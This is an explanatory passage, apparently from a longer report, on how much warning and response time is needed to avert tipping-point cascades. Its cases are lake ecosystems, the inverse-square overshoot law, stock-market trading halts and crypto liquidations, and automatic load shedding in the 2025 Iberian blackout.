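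Biggs and colleagues also tracked the usual warning signs, such as growing variability, and found that they rose strongly only once the shift had begun. If the signs become clear on the day the shift begins, L is about ten years for a cut in fishing, which should be enough time for even a slow agency to change the rules. Tree planting would have had to start 45 years earlier to save the lake. Carpenter explained the difference in a university news release, Devitt's *Study* (2009), saying "it takes too long to grow the trees".

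Faster decisions would help little with the trees, because most of the delay comes after somebody has acted. A warning would have to come decades earlier to help. Biggs and colleagues suggest that researchers look for a critical level of each indicator at which managers should act, instead of waiting to detect a rise. Researchers later did something similar when they stopped fertilising a lake once its signals passed preset limits. They could remove the cause immediately, so their success doesn't show that a critical level would give enough warning for a slow remedy.

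The exact numbers of years come from one model of one kind of fishery and would change with different settings. The contrast between the two remedies is more likely to hold elsewhere. *Turning back from the brink* (2010), the Stockholm Resilience Centre's summary of the study, concludes that managers should not wait for visible damage before acting, because by then it is often too late.

### Phosphorus in a lake

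Contamin and Ellison (2009), in *Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems*, studied how phosphorus turns a clear lake green. They used an existing model with settings estimated for Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. Phosphorus reaches the water from farm soil or from a factory's pipe, and much of it sinks into the sediment. Once the water contains enough phosphorus, the sediment starts to release some of its own. The release rate, as a share of its maximum, is

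X⁸ ÷ (2.4⁸ + X⁸)

where X is the phosphorus in the water, in grams per square metre of lake. At 1.2 grams the share is only 0.4 percent. It reaches 9 percent at 1.8 grams and 50 percent at 2.4 grams, the level at which Contamin and Ellison count the lake as having shifted. Most of this feedback therefore appears late, when the water already holds a lot of phosphorus.

Contamin and Ellison slowly raised the inputs until the lake shifted. They then went back a number of years, introduced a response and ran the model again, 200 times for each combination of settings. They tried three responses:

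- A fast response starts immediately and ends all the inputs it targets within two years.
- An intermediate response starts after five years and takes another ten to cut them by 90 percent.
- A slow response starts after ten years and takes another fifty to cut them by half.

They conclude that managers need at least 20 years' warning to bring the risk of a shift below 5 percent, even if they can act quickly and forcefully. But the figure depends on the source of the phosphorus. For a factory's discharge, even the slow response worked with 30 years' warning. For farm runoff, the fast response needed at least 35 years and the slow one at least 70, so 20 years would not be a safe minimum for a lake surrounded by farms.

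Runoff is harder to control because the soil stores phosphorus. At the rate used in the model, soil that received no more fertiliser would take about 600 years to lose half its phosphorus. Stopping fertiliser completely would lower the runoff by only about 4 percent in 35 years. It would mainly keep the runoff from rising, and if the lake already receives more phosphorus than it can absorb in the long run, that only postpones the shift.

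Contamin and Ellison also conclude that the warning needed grows exponentially as managers take longer to act or act less forcefully. The increase from 35 to 70 years for runoff shows that slower action requires earlier warning, but three kinds of response are too few to establish that the growth is exponential.

They then checked how much warning the indicators could provide, scoring each by its errors and counting a late warning as five times as bad as a premature one. The two best indicators, which measured fluctuations within each year, had error scores below 30 percent over the following periods.

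| Cause and response | Warning needed | Warning available |
|---|---|---|
| Factory discharge, slow response | 30 years | Up to 40 years |
| Farm runoff, fast response | At least 35 years | Up to 5 years |
| Farm runoff, slow response | At least 70 years | Up to 5 years |

Responding to runoff required more warning because the soil released phosphorus slowly. Runoff also gave less warning because it varies a great deal with the weather, and that variation hid the signal.

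### Acting earlier or cutting deeper

Acting more forcefully can partly make up for a late warning. In another set of simulations, a factory wanted to discharge phosphorus into a lake that already received farm runoff. A manager let inputs grow until an alarm went off, then capped them at a percentage of their level at that moment. With a cap of 100 percent, the lake still shifted in 69 percent of the runs. A cap of 90 percent reduced this to 18 percent, and a cap of 75 percent to 2 percent.

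Acting on weaker evidence had a similar effect. The alarm went off when a spike in the indicator exceeded the average of recent spikes by a chosen number of standard deviations. With the cap at 90 percent, the lake shifted in 67 percent of runs with a threshold of 20 standard deviations, 19 percent with 10 and 1.2 percent with 5. These figures leave out the cost of unnecessary action, which a sensitive alarm would make more common, so they don't show whether the most sensitive setting is worth using.

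The 90 percent cap also needed a very early warning. The risk rose steeply if detection came less than about 60 years before the shift, and with about 30 years' warning a shift was almost certain. Thirty years had been enough for the slow response to a factory's discharge, but that response eventually halved the discharge, whereas this manager left the lake close to its limit.

A response that came too late to prevent the shift was still worth making, because the lake became clear again sooner when the response began earlier.

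### Why crossing a threshold need not be final

In the fishery, a response could still work ten years into the shift, because the outcome depends on where the ball is as well as on the shape of the valley. Beyond a tipping threshold there is no valley left to hold the ball, but the ground is almost level at first, so the ball starts to roll very slowly. If somebody reverses the condition soon enough, the valley forms again with the ball still inside it.

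The point of no return can therefore come some time after the system crosses the threshold. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, worked out roughly how long. They considered a condition that rises slowly past the threshold, reaches a peak and comes back down. The system avoids tipping if

d × E × t² ≤ 16

Here E is the greatest excess over the threshold, t is the total time spent above it, and d is a property of the system. Quadrupling the excess halves the time available.

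The law applies to folds, the most commonly studied kind of threshold, where the valley floor and the ridge move toward each other until both disappear. Contamin and Ellison developed their method for systems without folds, so the decades they found cannot be checked against the law.

1. Near the threshold, the ball's position x changes at a rate of a(e + κx²). The excess e is the amount by which the condition is above the threshold, so it is negative below it. The constants a and κ describe the system.
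2. At a distance D below the threshold, e = −D. The valley floor is at x = −√(D/κ) and the ridge is at x = +√(D/κ). A ball near the floor returns to it at a recovery rate of 2a√(κD). The square of this rate divided by D is 4a²κ, which is the same at every distance. This is d.
3. Now let the condition overshoot along a parabola, e = E(1 − 4s²/t²), where s is the time measured from the peak. Suppose the ball moves at a steady speed k, so that x = ks. This fits the equation in step 1 if k = aE and κk² = 4E/t². Combining the two gives 4a²κ × E × t² = 16.
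4. On this path, the ball begins on the valley floor and ends exactly on the ridge. If the excess is any smaller or shorter, the ball rolls back. If it is any larger or longer, the ball rolls away.

A manager is unlikely to know d, but step 2 gives a way to replace it. Recovery time is one divided by the recovery rate, so d = 1 ÷ (recovery time² × D). Substituting this into the law gives

t ≤ 4 × recovery time × √(D/E)

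where the recovery time is the one measured at a small distance D below the threshold. If D and E are equal, the system can spend up to four recovery times above the threshold. A lake with a recovery time of one year would have four years, and a computer system with a recovery time of 100 milliseconds would have 0.4 seconds.

| Recovery time at distance D | Excess a quarter of D | Excess equal to D | Excess four times D |
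|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 5 minutes | 40 minutes | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 100 milliseconds | 0.8 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

### How much of that time is left for the response?

The response has less time to stop the rise than the table suggests, because t also includes the time the condition takes to fall back below the threshold. On a parabolic path, the condition peaks halfway through t. If the table gives four years, the rise must stop by the end of the second year, which leaves two years for the condition to fall back below the threshold.

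Suppose an alarm goes off at the moment of crossing, and the excess will equal D. An operator who needs ten minutes to stop the rise can then succeed only if the system's recovery time is at least five minutes. If the recovery time is 100 milliseconds, the rise has to stop within 200 milliseconds, which is too fast for any operator. The automatic stop in the invented network took 50 milliseconds, which would leave 150 milliseconds for detection.

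A delay also makes the excess larger, because the condition keeps rising in the meantime. If it crosses the threshold at speed v and then follows the parabola, E = v × t/4. Putting this into the formula gives

t ≤ 4 × (recovery time² × D/v)^(1/3)

D/v is the time the condition would take to cover the distance D at that speed. For example, if a lake's recovery time is one year at a point eight years short of the threshold, the lake can spend up to eight years above the threshold, and the rise must stop within four years. If the condition moves eight times as fast, the lake can spend only four years above the threshold, and the rise must stop within two years.

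Because of the cube root, halving the speed at which fertiliser builds up in the lake would lengthen the time available by only about 26 percent. It would also delay the crossing, and that delay may be worth much more if the lake is still some way from its threshold.

### A test on the Indian monsoon

Ritchie and colleagues applied the law to a simplified model of the Indian summer monsoon. In summer the land is warmer than the ocean, which draws moist winds inland. The moisture falls as rain and releases heat, which strengthens the winds. If haze or changes in land use make the region reflect too much sunlight, the land warms less and this feedback loop can fail. The region now reflects about 47 percent of incoming sunlight, and the model's threshold is about 53 percent.

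If reflection peaks half a percentage point above the threshold, the model's monsoon survives for about 30 years above it. If the peak is two percentage points above, the monsoon survives for only about 15 years. Quadrupling the excess halves the survival time, as the law predicts.

The formula matches the model less closely the further reflection rises above the threshold. In one scenario, reflection peaks about 2.7 points above it. The formula gives a limit of roughly 13.6 years above the threshold, but in the model the monsoon fails if reflection stays there for longer than about 12.7 years. An error of about a year is small for such a simple formula, but it overestimates the time available, so a manager who used all 13.6 years would lose the monsoon.

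These figures are not a forecast for India, because the model leaves out most of the atmosphere. Ritchie and colleagues mention earlier research suggesting that the threshold is too far away to reach in the near future. They add that the models behind that research handle haze poorly, so the monsoon could be closer to the threshold than the research suggested.

### When there is less time, or none

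The formula is accurate only for small, slow overshoots that resemble a parabola near their peak. Conditions in engineered systems often jump instead. If the condition jumps from a distance D below the threshold to an equal distance above it, stays there, and then jumps back, solving the equation from step 1 gives a limit of π recovery times above the threshold instead of four. The computer system with a recovery time of 100 milliseconds would have about 0.31 seconds instead of 0.4. A larger jump would leave even less time, and if the jump is so large that the equation no longer describes the system, neither figure is reliable.

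Random disturbances make the limit less certain. At the limit, the ball ends up balanced on the ridge, so the slightest knock determines which way it falls. A knock can also carry the ball over a low ridge before the condition has even reached the threshold. Ritchie and colleagues found that the law still holds approximately if the disturbances are weak enough. If they are strong relative to the speed at which the condition changes, tipping becomes almost certain. A slow overshoot is therefore not always safer than a quick one of the same size, since it leaves more time for a run of knocks to push the ball over the ridge.

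A manager also has to know where the threshold is, because both D and E are distances from it. Managers can estimate the recovery time from ordinary records, but not these distances. Few managers of real lakes could fill in the formula, let alone managers of markets or groups of AI agents. The law is a better reason to act after a suspected crossing than to delay action before one. If managers believe they have crossed the threshold, a rapid reversal may still work, and every reduction in the excess gives them more time.

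In a cascade, one failing system may push the next past its threshold. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues, 2026) extends the law to a slow system that affects a fast one. In the paper's examples, the slow system tips and temporarily pushes the fast one towards its own threshold. If the connection is weak, the fast system never crosses that threshold. With a somewhat stronger connection, it crosses and comes back, and with an even stronger one, it tips too. A cascade can therefore stop at the second system even after that system has crossed its threshold.

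The time available depends on how much the two systems differ in speed. If the push depends on the state of the slow system, the criterion in Sinet and colleagues implies that halving that system's speed roughly halves the excess the fast system can survive, because the push lasts longer. They illustrate the criterion with simple models in which Atlantic currents interact with the Amazon rainforest or the Greenland ice sheet. The criterion covers influence in only one direction. In a power grid, each failing line adds to the load on many others, so operators have no reason to expect the same formula to hold.

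A sudden shock may leave no such period. The derivation assumes that the ball starts on or near the valley floor. If a shock has already thrown the ball over the ridge, restoring the old conditions brings back the valley but does not return the ball to it. The database with the retry problem fails this way because retries keep it overloaded after the fault is over. Engineers would have to stop the retries, or hold new requests below 500 a second until the queue cleared. Repairing the fault would have been enough only in the first two seconds, before any sender had retried.

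## Do automatic trading halts stop market cascades?

When prices fall very fast, exchanges stop trading for a set time so that no more sales go through while potential buyers work out what has happened. Engineers do something similar when they hold back new requests so that the overloaded database can clear its queue and recover. Trading halts are automatic, so they can start quickly enough for almost any market cascade. But critics argue that a halt can push the trouble into other markets or bring on the selling it is meant to interrupt.

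### The crash of 6 May 2010

The halt that most plausibly stopped a cascade lasted five seconds. It came in the middle of the crash that VPIN's designers claimed to have predicted. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, jointly investigated the crash.

The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describes an already fragile market. Worries about European government debt had pushed prices down all day. In the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, the value of waiting buy orders fell from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 14:30 New York time. When fewer buy orders are waiting, a sale of a given size uses up a larger share of them and pushes the price down further.

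The trigger came at 14:32, when a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in shares it held. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number, partly by hand and partly with programs that accounted for price. This program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it finished in about 20 minutes.

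That rule created a feedback loop. If 10,000 contracts are traded in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If trading firms then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 50,000, the program sells 4,500, even though no new buyer has arrived.

The early buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within moments and try not to hold much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 from 14:41 through 14:44. The price fell by about 3 percent in those four minutes. In the 15 seconds from 14:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, many with each other, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The waiting buy orders had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7 percent.

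At 14:45:28 the futures exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds. It was designed for stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through, according to the Institute for Financial Markets (IFM, 2011). When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

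### How much did the five seconds explain?

The best evidence that the pause helped is the timing of the mutual fund company's sales. Its program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 14:45 and sold the rest by about 14:51, while prices were rising, so the end of the sale cannot have caused the recovery. The CFTC and SEC staff found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause, and concluded that a pause can give traders time to reconsider and programs time to reset.

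But the safeguard stops trading only during a very steep fall, when prices may already be low enough to attract buyers. The E-Mini's price might have started to recover at about the same time without it, and one crash is not enough evidence to tell whether the safeguard caused the recovery.

The pause did not stop the trouble in individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had set their programs to pause after large price moves so that staff could check what was happening. As futures plunged, many of these private pauses took effect at about the same time. Some firms returned with less generous prices, and a significant number withdrew altogether. An exchange halt stops both buyers and sellers, but these pauses removed buyers while sell orders from others kept arriving.

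Between 14:40 and 15:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below those at 14:40. Some shares sold for a penny because the only buy orders left were placeholders nobody had expected to use. Exchanges later cancelled these trades. Buyers returned, and most prices had recovered by about 15:00 without a general halt in share trading. The futures pause probably helped to end the fall in futures, but the recovery in shares shows that prices can also recover without a halt.

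### Today's halts and price bands

Two weeks after the crash, the SEC reported that exchanges had proposed a five-minute pause for individual shares that moved too sharply. The SEC says price bands, known as "limit up-limit down", later replaced this trial scheme. A band prevents trades at extreme prices.

The SEC's investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* sets out the current limits:

| Rule | Limit | Result |
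|---|---|---|
| Market-wide, Level 1 | S&P 500 down 7% from its previous close | 15-minute halt if it happens before 15:25 |
| Market-wide, Level 2 | S&P 500 down 13% | 15-minute halt if it happens before 15:25 |
| Market-wide, Level 3 | S&P 500 down 20% | Trading ends for the day |
| Band for most large companies' shares | 5% above or below the recent average price | No trades outside the band, and a five-minute pause if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds |

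Level 1 and Level 2 halts can each happen only once a day, according to *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), a note by the law firm Sidley. During the flash crash of May 2010, the lowest limit was a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones index, and the index fell slightly less than that. The main indices had already lost over 4 percent that day before they dropped another 5 or 6 percent, so today's Level 1 limit of 7 percent would probably have stopped the whole market before prices reached their lowest point.

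For a single share, the exchanges calculate

band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

where the reference price is the average over the previous five minutes. A large company's share with a reference price of $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. Smaller companies and very cheap shares have wider bands. In the last 25 minutes of the day, the bands double for large companies' shares and for the cheapest shares of smaller companies, those priced at about $3 or less.

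The bands catch sudden price moves but can miss slow ones. If a share falls steadily by 1 percent a minute, the reference price, which is its five-minute average, is about 2.5 percent above the current price. Exchanges update the reference price only when it would change by at least 1 percent, but even with that delay the gap stays below the 5 percent limit. The share could lose a quarter of its value in half an hour without a pause, although a fall of 2 percent a minute would hit the band.

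Most contacts with a price band end within 15 seconds. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 times that a price reached the edge of its band. About 11 percent of these led to a pause, or about 43 pauses on an average trading day. The high share that ended within 15 seconds doesn't prove that the bands turned prices back, since a single badly priced order can touch the edge of a band and then disappear.

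### More than a thousand halts in a day

On Monday 24 August 2015, prices were already falling steeply before American exchanges opened. The E-Mini had dropped by 5 percent, the most its rules then allowed, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). In the first 15 minutes of trading, more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies fell to at least 10 percent below their previous close, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, a repost of the SEC's findings.

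The price bands set off 1,278 trading halts that day. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of them were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Most of these products are funds that own a collection of shares and trade like a single share.

Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. If the fund becomes too cheap, they buy it and sell the shares it owns. But nearly half of the shares the funds owned did not start trading on time on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), partly because of the exchange's own safeguards. Without prices for those shares, firms could not tell what a fund was worth or sell its holdings to limit their risk. Many funds fell, hit their price bands and stopped trading.

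The five-minute pauses often ended before this problem was solved. One speaker quoted in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* said the underlying markets had no time to settle, so some funds and rarely traded shares soon halted again. Eric Noll, who ran the brokerage Convergex, told an SEC committee that the firms expected to supply buyers often stayed out of the auctions that restarted trading. This prolonged the cycle of halts, according to *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*, a summary by the industry association SIFMA.

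Missing prices cannot explain all the price swings. A large fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 also swung wildly, although all Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on schedule. Four-fifths of exchange-traded products had no halts. The price bands may have protected some investors from absurd prices, even while repeated halts kept buyers away from other funds.

### China's four-day experiment

China introduced market-wide halts at the start of January 2016. A 5 percent fall in the main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall ended trading for the day. The market hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when it reached the second limit about two minutes after trading resumed from the first halt. That trading day lasted less than half an hour, and regulators withdrew the scheme immediately.

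The limits were only two percentage points apart, compared with six between Level 1 and Level 2 in the United States. After the first halt, investors who wanted to sell that day had good reason to hurry, because reaching the second limit would close the market. A 5 percent limit was also low for a market with such large daily swings.

Wang, Kim and colleagues studied how China's market-wide trading halts affected prices, volatility and traders' behaviour, and judged them a failure (*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*). According to MIT Sloan, Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, agreed that the halts were unsuccessful but asked whether a different design could have prevented the outcome.

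### Why traders may sell before a halt

Prices can fall faster as they approach the level that triggers a trading halt, which economists call the magnet effect. The simplest explanation is that investors who expect a halt try to sell before it starts. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which prices can also fall faster without panic.

In the model, investors disagree about a share's prospects, and the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares. While the market is open, the optimists can keep their debts under control by selling a little whenever the price falls. They can't do that during a halt, so they have to sell the shares they bought with borrowed money by the time it begins. The pessimists will take on those shares only at a lower price.

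Investors anticipate this, so the price starts to fall before the halt. Suppose that a share would trade at $97 if no halt were possible but at $90 once a halt begins. If q is the chance of a halt, and investors care only about the average outcome, the price is roughly

price = 97 − 7q

Bad news that would otherwise cut the price by $1 now also makes a halt more likely, which cuts the price again. If each $1 fall raises q by k, the total fall is

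1 ÷ (1 − 7k) dollars

Far from the limit, k might be 0.01, and the price falls by $1.08. Close to the limit, k might be 0.1, and the price falls by $3.33 on the same news. These numbers are invented and the calculation is much simpler than the model, but it shows how a halt can become more likely as the price nears the limit that triggers it.

In the full model, price swings and trading volume rise sharply near the limit, and large falls become more likely than large gains. In an earlier version, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) also found that a halt rule tends to lower the share price and raises the overall chance of reaching the limit. Chen and colleagues report that market data support their predictions, but such evidence is hard to interpret because a market that has fallen almost to its limit would be volatile even without a halt rule. Their argument applies best to planned, well-known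 limits, because traders who have never thought about a limit have no reason to rush to trade before it is reached.

### What the defenders reply

In *Circuit breakers and market runs*, Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) compare some market falls to bank runs. An investor may sell a sound share only because others are selling, just as the depositors of the invented bank might withdraw only because others did. A halt gives these investors a chance to see that the share is still sound. Bongaerts and colleagues call halts the standard tool against such runs, but say it is often unclear how best to set them.

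Chen and colleagues' own model is compatible with this defence. A halt harms investors who trade to share risks, but it can help overall if much of the trading is irrational speculation. Whether a halt helps therefore depends on why people are selling, which an automatic rule cannot detect.

American experience gives the defenders some support. According to Moomoo's *What is Circuit Breakers?*, a broker's guide, the United States had one market-wide halt before 2020 and four in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. All four were Level 1 halts, and the market, unlike China's, never fell to the next limit. However, the S&P 500 ended two of those days more than 9 percent down. If its limits had been as close together as China's, trading would have ended early on both days. Chen has questioned whether so many pauses were necessary during "a major fundamental shock". Investors had good reason to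 think companies were worth less, and a pause could not change that.

In a 2026 letter about the LULD Plan, the exchanges that run the price bands say the bands have reduced the harm from sudden price moves. The exchanges are judging their own scheme, but they have also changed it in response to its failures. The NYSE notes that they revised their automated reopening auctions after August 2015. If buyers and sellers are still too far apart, a pause can now continue in five-minute steps, and the range of acceptable reopening prices widens with each step. Other exchanges have to wait for the share's main exchange to reopen trading.

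Another proposal is to trigger halts according to how much prices are swinging instead of at a fixed price. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical study, also finds a magnet effect, but a weaker one under this kind of rule. The moving bands for single shares are a partial version of it, because traders cannot know hours ahead exactly where the band will be, but the market-wide limits stay fixed all day.

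### Cryptocurrency exchanges in October 2025

Cryptocurrency markets have automatic rules that force sales, but no rule that stops the whole market. On 10 and 11 October 2025, they went through one of their largest cascades of forced sales, according to *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026).

Much of the trading was in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of an asset such as Bitcoin and never expire. Some exchanges let traders hold positions worth up to 125 times their deposit, compared with about 10 to 15 times for share-index futures in Chicago. At 125 times, a 0.8 percent fall in price wipes out the deposit.

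Chitra (2025), in *Autodeleveraging*, gives the example of a trader who deposits $1,000 to hold a $10,000 position. The exchange may liquidate the position, or sell it by force, once the price has fallen by 9 percent, while $100 of the deposit is left to cover a poor sale. Each forced sale can push the price down further and set off the next. If the price drops by 12 percent before the exchange can sell, the trader has lost $1,200 and the exchange is $200 short.

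The exchange first covers such gaps from an insurance fund. If the fund runs out, the exchange turns to autodeleveraging, a last resort in which it closes the profitable positions of traders who bet on a fall and uses part of their gains to cover the loss. Most exchanges rank these traders by profit multiplied by leverage and start with the highest.

*Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) notes that several large exchanges had to use auto-deleveraging in October 2025. One of them, Hyperliquid, closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes, or nearly $3 million a second. Chitra estimates that Hyperliquid took $45 million to $51.7 million more from winning traders than it needed to cover the losses, though the estimate depends on which alternative rule he compares Hyperliquid's with. He also suggests that Binance, a larger exchange, overused auto-deleveraging far more.

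Autodeleveraging can slow a cascade because the exchange closes losing positions against winning ones, so it does not have to sell into a market without buyers. It also keeps the exchange solvent. But some traders hold their winning positions to offset losses on another exchange. If autodeleveraging closes those positions during the fall, the traders lose that protection and may have to sell elsewhere.

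Halting trading at a single exchange would have been a difficult alternative. Its customers would have been unable to trade while prices kept moving on other exchanges, and their debts could have grown until it reopened. A general halt would require competing exchanges in different countries to stop trading at the same time. American share exchanges can do this because they all follow the same rules.

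It is also hard to tell afterwards whether a pause would have helped. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), a study of seven cryptocurrency cascades, reports that Binance no longer publishes records of individual liquidations. Its daily totals show how much it sold, but not which sales led to others within the hour.

### What a halt buys

A halt moves the point of no return later. A response works without a halt if D + R < N, where D is the detection time, R the response latency and N the time from the trigger to the point of no return. If a halt of length H begins before that point and stops the selling everywhere that matters, the condition becomes

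D + R < N + H

Suppose a market will pass its point of no return after three minutes, a detector needs ten seconds to issue a warning, and a trading firm's staff need ten minutes to respond. The staff would be more than seven minutes late. A five-minute pause would still leave them about two minutes late, but a 15-minute halt would give them almost eight minutes to spare. A five-minute pause that the exchange can extend once would also be long enough.

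The five-second halt in May 2010 was long enough only for machines to react and for orders already on their way to arrive. Longer halts let people return, but only if they are available and prepared. The exchanges' plan for overnight trading, due to start on 6 December 2026, reflects this. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approves price bands about 20 percent wide on each side, without automatic pauses. A share's main exchange can still choose to halt it, and the share then stays closed for the rest of the night session so that trading resumes when more buyers are likely to be present.

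On 24 August 2015, trading firms had staff at their desks, but many would not buy funds whose value they couldn't calculate. A firm could prepare by deciding in advance how to estimate a fund's value when half of the shares it holds aren't trading, how much it is willing to lose, and who can approve a purchase. It could then use the five-minute halt to check the news and place an order. A firm that leaves those decisions until the halt probably won't make them before trading resumes.

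## What has automatic protection achieved in power grids, computer networks and earthquake alerts?

Nobody can pause a failing power grid, a fast computer worm or an earthquake while people decide what to do, the way an exchange can pause trading. People have almost no time to act once the event starts, so a machine has to carry out the whole response, following a rule that somebody chose beforehand.

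### Disconnecting some customers to save the rest

Supply in a power grid has to match demand from moment to moment. If a large power station fails, the remaining generators make up the difference for a few seconds with energy stored in their spinning rotors. This slows the rotors, and the frequency of the current falls below its normal level, which in Europe is 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz). It falls at roughly

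50 × shortfall ÷ (2 × H) hertz per second

The shortfall is the missing power as a share of demand, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy in the rotors could supply the whole grid. If H is five seconds and the shortfall is a tenth, frequency falls by half a hertz every second. In this example, it reaches about 47.5 Hz in five seconds. Generators may then start disconnecting to avoid damage, which makes the shortfall worse.

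Relays at substations can stop a fall in frequency by disconnecting customers in blocks. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), a technical note from an American electricity research institute, explains that each relay opens its breaker when frequency has stayed below a set level for a set time. Under European Union rules for the continental grid, relays disconnect the first 5 percent of demand at 49.0 Hz and should have disconnected about 45 percent by 48.0 Hz, after at least six stages. The equipment must be able to act within 150 milliseconds of frequency reaching each level.

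In the example, frequency reaches 49.0 Hz after two seconds. The first stage then halves the shortfall, so frequency falls half as fast. If a second stage at 48.8 Hz disconnects another 5 percent, supply matches demand again and the fall stops at about 48.76 Hz, less than three seconds after the power station failed.

Nobody could choose in three seconds which districts to cut off, so engineers and officials make that choice in advance. The relays don't need to communicate with each other, because frequency is nearly the same across the whole grid. A relay in one substation can therefore detect a shortage that began hundreds of kilometres away.

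EPRI reports that over the past five years, the relays that automatically disconnect demand have increasingly disconnected less than expected during major failures. One cause is rooftop solar power. On a sunny day, a district may send power to the grid, so cutting it off removes supply instead of demand.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

In the Iberian blackout of 2025, the relays worked as designed, but Spain and Portugal still lost all their power. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it as the first blackout in which the cascade spread through excessively high voltage.

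*The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that voltage depends on reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Equipment lowers the voltage nearby when it absorbs reactive power and raises it when it produces reactive power. Power lines absorb reactive power when heavily loaded and produce it when lightly loaded. Reactive power can't travel far without causing large differences in voltage, so every region needs its own means of controlling voltage.

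Spain was short of such control that day, especially in the south-west. Wind and solar plants, many of them in that region, supplied about 70 percent of the country's electricity. Under Spanish rules, they absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Only ten conventional plants were continuously adjusting their reactive power in response to the voltage, and few of them were in the south-west.

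The grid began to oscillate half an hour before the blackout. From 12:03 to 12:08, power and voltage in Spain and Portugal swung about once every 1.6 seconds. Investigators traced this oscillation to the controls of a renewable power plant. From 12:19 to 12:22, Iberian generators swung in opposition to those in eastern Europe, more slowly, about once every five seconds.

Spanish operators responded by reconnecting ten power lines, reducing exports to France and switching off some reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. ENTSO-E says these measures damped the oscillations. But they also raised the voltage, because the lines carried less power and fewer reactors were absorbing reactive power. EPRI notes that oscillations kept returning that morning and concludes that the operators suppressed them without removing their cause. Two Spanish electricity companies, Iberdrola and Endesa,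 sponsored EPRI's work, so it is not disinterested.

At 12:32, voltages on the main grid were still below 420 kilovolts (kV), inside the normal European range. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* takes the rest of the sequence from the panel's report:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise in many places. Over the next minute, wind and solar output falls by about 700 megawatts (MW) |
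| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Plants in several regions disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe; relays start disconnecting customers |
| 12:33:21 | The ordinary power lines to France disconnect |
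| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power and left the lines more lightly loaded. Both effects raised the voltage and pushed other plants over their limits. Some plants had limits lower than the rules allowed, or disconnected instantly when a short delay might have kept them connected through a brief spike. The rules also left little margin, because Spain let its main grid run at up to 435 kV and some plants only had to stay connected up to that same level.

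### Why disconnecting customers did not help

Klaus Kaschnitz, who coordinated the panel, placed the point of no return at 12:33:18, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring, coordination* (2026). That was 78 seconds after voltage began to rise and 21 seconds after the transformer disconnected. The relays measured frequency, which did not fall far enough to trigger them until about 12:33:19, after the point of no return.

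Cutting customers off sooner would also have been the wrong response. Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout*, a set of slides, that customers' equipment absorbs reactive power and their demand keeps the lines loaded, so cutting them off raised the voltage and made still more plants disconnect. The rule was based on the assumption that low frequency means a shortage of generation. There was a shortage by then, but high voltage was causing it.

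Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, likewise says that its defence systems activated as planned but could not isolate an incident of this kind. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the panel also found that the relays had met their requirements. Heavier rotors, which store more energy, would not have prevented the blackout either. In the panel's simulations, Spain and Portugal still fell out of sync with the rest of the European grid even with more stored energy.

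More capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, according to the same simulations. Much of the necessary equipment was already installed. ENTSO-E says about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators could not connect the rest in time because they had to switch it by hand. They had disconnected some of it minutes earlier, when the oscillations were pulling the voltage down. They had also told another conventional plant to start, but it was not ready before the blackout.

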